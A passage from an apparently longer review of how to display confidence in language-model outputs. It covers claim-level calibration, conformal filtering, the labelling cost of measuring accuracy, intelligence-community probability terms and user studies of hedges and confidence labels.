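Confidence scores for single claims are often poor at separating right from wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that for many models the AUROC for the smallest units of a text was between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Scores for whole lines did much better. Designers might therefore do better to colour lines or sentences, though readers must then work out which part of an amber line is doubtful.

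Checking claims against a source adds evidence that the model's own confidence lacks. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of checker on short biographies, using each person's Wikipedia page as the source. One was a language model prompted to score each claim, and the other was a much smaller program trained to judge whether one text implies another. The smaller program did as well or better. The paper reports that it used more than 100 times less computation, but the paper's own estimates imply about 29 times less than a single check by gpt-oss-20b, one of the language models. The difference may be because the researchers averaged five scores for each claim. With language models, asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and a larger model was not reliably better than a small one.

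The experiment assumed that the source contained the answer. In practice, a search may return the wrong document or an outdated one, and a claim can agree with a source that is wrong.

The designer then recalibrates the scores on labelled claims from the same field, as the previous section described, and divides them into stages that match the actions the reader can take. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* lists accepting an answer, rejecting it, retrieving more evidence and passing the answer to a person. Green could mean "use it", amber "look it up" and red "ask a specialist". The display should show each colour's measured accuracy and the number of claims checked, for example "green: 95% right in 200 checked claims".

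### Ten claims at 90%, and the cost of labels

Suppose that an answer contains ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

So the answer probably contains an error even though every claim deserves a fairly high score. For the whole answer to have a 90% chance of being right, each claim would need about a 99% chance.

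Errors in one answer are often not independent. If the model has confused two people with the same name, most of a biography may be wrong at once. If ten claims, each 90% likely to be right, are always right or wrong together, the chance that all ten are right is 90%, compared with 35% if their errors are independent. A designer therefore has to measure the accuracy of whole answers separately. The system that splits answers into 15-word claims combines their scores by taking the mean or the minimum, and both give 90% for these ten claims. That is the chance that a typical claim is right, but a reader who wants to forward the answer unchecked needs to know the chance that every claim is right.

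Publishing a stage's accuracy also takes a lot of labelling. For a margin of error of five percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of labelled claims is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

where p is the accuracy of the stage.

| Accuracy of the stage | Labelled claims needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 73 |
| 90% | 138 |
| 80% | 246 |
| 50% | 384 |

A stage near 90% needs about 140 labels. Stages closer to 50% need more, and a display with stages at 95%, 80% and 50% needs about 700 in total. Each version of the model needs a new set of labels for every field. With five fields and four versions a year, that is about 14,000 labels a year, or nearly 470 hours of work at two minutes per label.

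These are minimum figures, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If each answer has ten claims and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.1, the designer needs about 260 labels instead of 140. The designer can reduce the work by taking only one or two claims from each answer, and should choose them at random within each colour rather than rely on readers' corrections, which would come mostly from claims the readers already doubted.

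### Removing claims until the rest is reliable

Mohri and Hashimoto developed another approach, conformal filtering, which deletes doubtful claims until the remaining text meets a chosen error rate. The rate applies to whole answers, so it directly addresses the problem of the ten claims.

Suppose that a designer wants at least 80% of answers to contain no false claim, and has 50 past answers whose claims people have marked. For each answer, the designer finds the lowest cut-off at which all the surviving claims are true. If an answer has true claims scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and a false one scored 0.6, the cut-off must be just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.4. The designer sorts the 50 cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one at

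position = (number of answers + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up

Here 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so it is the 41st. A program then deletes every claim in new answers that scores below it.

A new answer has its own unknown safe cut-off. If the new answer comes from the same mix as the 50 old ones, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions when all the cut-offs are ranked together. The chosen cut-off is high enough for 41 of those positions, so the filtered answer has at least a 41/51 (80.4%) chance of containing no false claims.

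The filter works however bad the scores are, but it deletes more when they are worse. Using scores from repeated answers, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of error-free biographies from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The error-free share rose by about 15 percentage points for search queries, with a quarter of the claims deleted, and by a similar amount for mathematics, with a tenth deleted.

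The filter works like a binary alarm, so the reader never sees the scores of the claims it keeps. A designer could instead leave the rejected claims on the page and mark them in amber. The guarantee would still apply to the claims that passed the filter, and readers could look up the others.

An answer with no claims left counts as error-free, so the filter can meet a strict target by deleting every claim. Chen and colleagues found that at strict targets the deletions made many answers useless.

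The guarantee also holds only on average. If two thirds of the questions are easy, a rate of 80% could mean 95% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single cut-off with one that depends on features of the question, and reports more even reliability across groups. The result also depends on which answers people happened to mark. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, setting the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

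The assumption most likely to fail is that new answers come from the same mix as the marked ones. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3 4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, with a clear drop in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the marked answers as well brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

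*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tests a partial remedy on medical questions. The researchers put mostly easy questions in the marked set and mostly hard ones in the test set. They gave more weight to marked questions that resembled the test questions in features such as response length and consistency with other samples. This weighting reduced the harm from the mismatch, but it assumes that questions with similar features have the same error rate in both sets. Afrin and Shihab prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable without fresh labels.

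Deleting claims causes a further problem in reasoning, because a step may make no sense without the one before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore maps the dependencies between claims and filters the text so that the remaining claims still form a connected argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) criticizes the method for requiring the true dependencies, which may not be available in practice. A coloured display has a milder version of the deletion problem, because a conclusion that depends on a red step should not be green.

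### A fixed set of words

Words can replace colours if each word has a fixed meaning. US intelligence agencies have such a list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
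| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A program could apply this table to a language model's claims by choosing the word itself. It would print "likely" beside a claim with a recalibrated score of 70%, and an auditor could later check whether 55% to 80% of the claims marked "likely" were true. Letting the model choose the word is riskier. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models what probability each word stands for, on a scale from 0 to 100. In early tests, some models reversed the scale, so the study's prompt now states that a higher number means more likely.

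The ranges were designed for forecasts, and they suit factual claims less well. If most of a model's claims are at least 80% likely to be right, nearly all of them will get one of the top two labels. A label that covers 55% to 80% is also little help to a reader who wants to check every claim below 70%.

The table defines the words but doesn't show how often the analysts who use them are right. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces an official note that the intelligence community's judgments, unless otherwise stated, "are not derived via statistical analysis". An analyst's "likely" may therefore be no better supported by a measured record of accuracy than a model's 70%.

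The ODNI directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. This rule would be useful for any display, because readers can also confuse the two in generated summaries. If a model writes "the report considers an attack unlikely" and the display colours the sentence green, the green should mean that the report really does consider it unlikely, but a hurried reader could take it as a judgment about the attack.

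How to test a model against the whole directive still seems to be an open question. A US Air Force unit proposed Air University's research topic *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, which is about how to verify that a model meets the directive's standards of objectivity, political independence and traceable sources.

### Prototypes for intelligence summaries

In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues designed displays for intelligence analysts who read summaries written by language models. They worked for a year with language analysts, computer scientists and psychologists, sketched about 150 ways to mark doubtful passages and kept eight. All eight change the text instead of adding a gauge beside it, so readers don't have to look away. Four of them strike through the doubtful words, fade them, blur them or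 cover them in something like television static. The other four use a background that fills like a liquid, a patterned background, a zigzag underline and a heavier typeface.

Each design has three degrees, for doubts that are conceivable, likely or obvious. In the strikethrough, static and blur designs, a passage with obvious doubts is almost unreadable until the reader moves the cursor over it. This meets one of the team's criteria, that the text should feel as uncertain as it is supposed to be, but it also hides a passage that may be true.

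In the proposed system, one AI agent writes the summary and another compares it with its sources, flags passages and explains each flag. The team lists five kinds of doubt: a misread term, a mistaken reference, an unsupported leap, a source that shouldn't be taken at its word, and a claim with no evidence. In their example of a mistaken reference, a secretly recorded conversation mentions "the Avalon secretary", a fictional official. After more than five minutes of unintelligible sound, a voice says that "he" plans an ultimatum. The summary attributes the ultimatum to the Secretary of Labor, although "he" could be anyone. A program that splits text into claims can make the same mistake when it replaces pronouns with names.

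An analyst who knows the kind of doubt knows what to check, which a percentage cannot show. But the prototypes run on scripted content, without a working AI, so the three degrees have no measured accuracy. Passages flagged "obvious" might be wrong 90% of the time, or 40%. Analysts can also choose how many flags to see. The strictest setting shows all three degrees and the most lenient shows only the obvious ones, so under a lenient setting an unmarked sentence may have passed every check or may contain a likely error whose flag is hidden. A working version would need a published error rate for unmarked text at each setting.

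### Where the design can work

Labelled cases build up fastest in work where the same kind of question recurs and somebody eventually learns the answer, as in computer security. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, designed a display for analysts who must investigate or dismiss alerts about network traffic. The detector is an ordinary classifier, not a language model, and they tested it on public data with each connection labelled harmless or malicious. The display recalibrates the classifier's probabilities and recommends investigating any alert above a cut-off based on costs. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, by the same rule as for the plant's lights.

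They report far smaller losses than with raw scores, but no people took part in the simulation. It assumed that analysts who saw raw scores would investigate only above 70% and that those who saw a recommendation would follow it, and these assumptions account for much of the result. The stages also need work, because the display labels alerts between 45% and 55% "high uncertainty" and recommends investigating them as a precaution, when a cut-off of 9% would lead to the same recommendation anyway. The alerts that leave an analyst unsure what to do are those near 9%.

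Language models do plenty of work of this kind, such as extracting dates and amounts from contracts, assigning standard codes to medical records or answering questions from a product manual. In each case a designer can define an error, draw a random sample every month and have people label the errors in it. When the provider changes the model, the old percentages should be removed from the display until somebody has measured new ones.

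A judgment about what a foreign president intends is very different. Specialists may disagree about what would count as being right, and the truth may stay secret for decades. A warning can also change what the president does, much as a pilot's turn after a conflict alert removes the conflict. Above all, nobody has 140 comparable cases to label, because each crisis has its own people and circumstances. A model can still write that an attack is 70% likely, and the figure may be sensible, but no designer can honestly report a measured accuracy for it.

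Some political questions fall in between. Whether two governments will sign a treaty by June has a clear answer in July, so a record of such forecasts could build up over several years. By then, however, the model that made the early forecasts would probably be obsolete.

Even for a judgment of intent, a display can grade whether the sources support what the summary attributes to them. The checking agent proposed by Armstrong and colleagues compares a summary with its sources in this way, and people can label many such comparisons. If the summary reads "the president told an aide that he would attack", a green mark could mean that the transcript contains that statement. The analyst would still have to judge whether the president meant it, and the display would show no colour for that judgment.

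## How readers use confidence shown with generated text

A graded display helps only if readers rely more on the answers it marks as likely to be right. Researchers have tested how several thousand people react to displayed confidence, but in some of the experiments the confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Those experiments can show whether people notice a warning, but not whether a calibrated display would help them, because even a reader who followed the uninformative display perfectly would gain nothing from it.

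### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Most generated answers come without a confidence rating, so readers have to judge them by the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers do this. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two older models, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from token probabilities.

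| Model | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's own probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers spread the questions roughly evenly over levels of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and people used to asking chatbots easier questions might reasonably have expected more. The choice of questions would not explain the readers' low AUROC, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

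In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose with the stated certainty, as they should, but also with length. Long explanations were no better than a bare statement of certainty for telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.54 and 0.57).

Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only readers' estimates from cases where it did, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer with low internal confidence. For all three models, these estimates were better calibrated than those in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

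This is the best evidence that readers can use informative wording, but no participant in the experiment used a display with such wording. Each participant saw all three phrases on answers of every quality, so "I am sure" did not indicate which answers were good. A display that always matched its wording to the model's confidence might have a larger effect, because readers could learn to trust it.

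Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. An operator who distrusts an alarm can let the container pass, but a reader who distrusts option B still has to choose between A, C and D. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can look it up or ask somebody else.

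### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers, four right and four wrong, from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot. For one group, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

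| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges, while impersonal hedges did neither. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results do not establish that the first-person wording made the difference. Within the groups, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on agreement. People agreed with 84.7% of the answers without it and 70.9% of those with it, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% for the first-person hedge. The first-person wording did make people significantly less willing to use the system in future.

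First-person hedges also raised the share of answers for which people reported doing their own internet search, from 23% to 34%.

Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, a hedged answer was just as likely to be right as any other. The hedges still helped, because half of the system's answers were wrong and readers agreed with it too often, which any warning would reduce. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised readers' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the system got wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on those it got right. If we count agreement with a right answer as a hit and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm, readers' d′ was 1.26 without the hedge and 1.29 with it, so the hedge made readers less willing to agree but barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

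The benefit therefore depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, and people react as they did here, a random first-person hedge raises accuracy only when

8.4 × (1 − p) > 3.0 × p

which means when p is below about 74%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same hedge would cost readers nearly two percentage points of accuracy. The impersonal hedge would start to do harm at about 57%. These break-even points are rough, since they rest on small differences, but they show why a warning on every answer from a good model could make its users less accurate.

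### A confidence label on one answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest experiment, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had source icons, a confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Right and wrong answers both appeared with high and low confidence, so here too the display carried no information about correctness.

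On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when the displayed confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The difference is real but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the displayed confidence affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. Even when the displayed confidence was low, the average rating was above the scale's midpoint of 3.

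The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The type of indicator no longer made any difference. People may still have used the confidence ratings, because this result compares the six types of screenshot, and each type with a confidence display combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. If high ratings raise trust and low ones reduce it, the average can stay the same. It is also unsurprising that people ignore an estimate once they know the result, and they may still want one beforehand.

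Trust responded strongly to the result, rising by 0.45 points on average when the answer turned out to be right and falling by 1.42 when it was wrong. Overall, trust fell slightly more among people who had seen high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable. But indicators that are too cautious could make readers doubt good answers.

Before the experiment, the team interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what "85% confidence" meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can therefore mislead readers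 who think it measures something else.

### Marks inside an answer

A confidence rating for a whole answer doesn't show which part to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared uncertainty displays at three levels of detail in a study of 192 people with some higher education. The study used eight medical questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. One group saw a bar with the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. A third saw red shading on individual words, darker where the token probability was lower. A fourth saw no uncertainty display. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

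The d′ values in this table are calculated from the published averages. As before, agreeing with a right answer is a hit and agreeing with a wrong one is a false alarm.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 0.90 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 1.02 | 65% |

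Shading the words raised agreement from 67% to 73%, and people agreed more with both right and wrong answers. The researchers suggest that word-level marks reassure people. This seems plausible, because most words in a fluent answer have a high probability even when the answer is wrong, so most of the text stays unshaded. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, and the differences in d′ could be due to chance.

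Showing people a diagram with a score for each step reduced outside checking. They opened a link for 32% of answers, down from 56% without scores, and ran a search for 25%, down from 34%. The researchers see a risk that people may treat the diagram as a substitute for checking. But people with the diagram still searched on 34% of the wrong answers, the same as the average for people without scores, and on only 16% of the right ones, so most of the searches they skipped were unnecessary. They still agreed with half of the wrong answers, so the searches they did make often failed to correct the error.

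The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The bar and the diagram used confidence that the model stated, while the shading used token probabilities, and the three displays looked nothing alike. The researchers defend this as realistic because each level of detail needs its own method. They also deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, to match what current systems might show. Some participants noticed that the certainty did not always match the quality of the answers. The results are a good reason not to show raw scores, but they are weak evidence about scores that someone has checked.

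The usefulness of highlights also depends on what they measure. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) reports an experiment with 30 programmers using an AI code-completion tool. They worked with plain completions, with the lowest-probability tokens highlighted, and with highlights on tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting the predicted edits led to faster work and more targeted changes. A predicted edit points to something the programmer may need to change, while a low token probability may only mean that a variable could have many equally good names.

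Marks can also prompt people to check. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) had people choose between two cars using a search tool based on a language model. When the tool signalled low confidence in particular measurements, people did more searches. The step-by-step diagram had the opposite effect. A car's dimensions are easy to look up, and a mark on one measurement shows exactly what to look for, while a diagram of arguments gives the reader more to study on the same page.

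### Traffic lights and decimals

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) used a display that did warn of the system's errors. In their experiment, 104 people played customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters and chose one of eight prewritten replies to each email. A simulated AI system ranked the replies. For two of the ten emails, it ranked the wrong reply first, with low confidence, and the right one second. Half of the participants saw the confidence as a traffic light and half as a decimal.

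| Email with a wrong first choice | Confidence, first and second reply | Lights, first and second reply | Correct with lights | Correct with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 43 of 51 | 51 of 53 |
| The other | 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 45 of 51 | 35 of 53 |

People did significantly better with decimals on one email and with lights on the other. On the first, the right reply had a red light, which discouraged some people from choosing it, although its score of 0.24 is fairly high for one of eight options. On the second, the right and wrong replies both had yellow lights, while the decimals made the wrong one look better. Over both emails, people chose the right reply 86% of the time with lights and 81% with decimals.

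The results for two emails can't show which format is better, and the difficulty of the emails may have affected the results. The groups also differed significantly on an email where the system's first choice was right, and the researchers could not explain why. But most people in both groups overruled the system when it was wrong, which readers in the medical experiments often failed to do. Their task was easier, since the product information gave them what they needed to judge the replies, and the right reply was always near the top of the list.

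### What readers knew about the display

Participants in likelihood alarm experiments were much better prepared than most of these readers. The table compares the reader experiments with the chemical plant experiment that used three displays.

| Study | Preparation | Link between displayed confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant alarms | 100 practice cases with feedback, then the true PPVs | Measured for each stage |
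| Markus and colleagues | Two practice emails and the system's overall accuracy (80%) | Low for both wrong first choices |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Detailed instructions | Matched afterwards by selecting cases |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | A tutorial and comprehension questions | Uncalibrated scores from the model |
| Kim and colleagues | Comprehension questions and one example | None |
| Warren and colleagues | None | None |

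None of the readers learned how often the text was correct at each level of confidence. In the last two experiments, the levels were unrelated to whether the text was correct, so there was no pattern to learn. Readers could rely only on what "I'm not sure" or "85%" usually means to them.

They also had little chance to learn from experience. If unhedged answers are right 90% of the time and hedged ones 50% of the time, a reader who checked four of each would expect about 3.6 of the unhedged answers and two of the hedged ones to be right. A gap that small could easily be luck. Telling readers the measured percentages would be quicker, as it was for the alarm operators.

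Training probably explains part of the difference between the alarm results and the reader results. Operators responded very differently to red and yellow lights, whereas high and low confidence moved the ratings in the largest reader experiment by 0.15 points. But the alarm's colours also carried real information, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from training. Training also has limits, since the people judging coloured dots knew how accurate their aid was and still overruled it too often. An experiment that gave readers measured stages, practice and feedback would separate these explanations, but none of the experiments here combined all three.

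### Intelligence analysts and soldiers

The readers in these experiments were mostly members of the public or students. Intelligence analysts work with uncertain reports every day, so they might read a confidence display more consistently. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested this in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* with 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. The material did not come from a language model. Participants saw charts that linked 12 people to an insurgent group, and estimated how likely each person was to belong to it. One chart showed the likelihood in words, another by the darkness of the lines and a third by their thickness.

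The words came from official lists. The table compares the midpoint of each term's official British range with the participants' median estimate.

| Term | Official midpoint | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% |
| Likely | 65% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% |

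Most of the medians are close, but "remote chance" is off by a factor of 12, and participants took it to be more probable than "highly unlikely". They were reading English as a foreign language, which may explain some of this. Participants also disagreed widely, with the highest and lowest estimates of the same term 64 percentage points apart on average. The average gap was 56 points for line darkness and 53 for line thickness, and the differences between the three formats were not significant.

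Individuals were not entirely consistent either. Four items appeared twice on each chart, and people gave the same estimate both times in 84% of cases for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Both copies were on the same page, so consistency over days or weeks might be lower. About a fifth of participants took darker lines to mean a lower probability, since nobody had told them which way the scale ran, so a display that fades doubtful text would need a legend.

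Official definitions may not be enough to make readers interpret probability words the same way. Dhami and colleagues cite research showing that people can't easily replace their own meanings for these words with official ones. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, also found that analysts use a wide range of language to express uncertainty. A program that always prints the same word for the same range of probabilities would remove that variation between writers, but readers would still interpret the word differently.

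Much less evidence exists on how analysts use confidence from a language model. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, proposed interviews with analysts at four national laboratories. The analysts would describe how they handle uncertainty now, then comment on model outputs that express it in different ways. In July 2025 the study was still awaiting ethical approval, and no results seem to have appeared since. For soldiers, the closest evidence is the research on combat identification aids, which involved no generated text.

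The interviews would show what analysts want, which may not be what helps them. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, people initially trusted answers with percentages less than answers with labels. Dreslin and Baweja leave to future work a controlled experiment that measures trust, reliance and decision accuracy.
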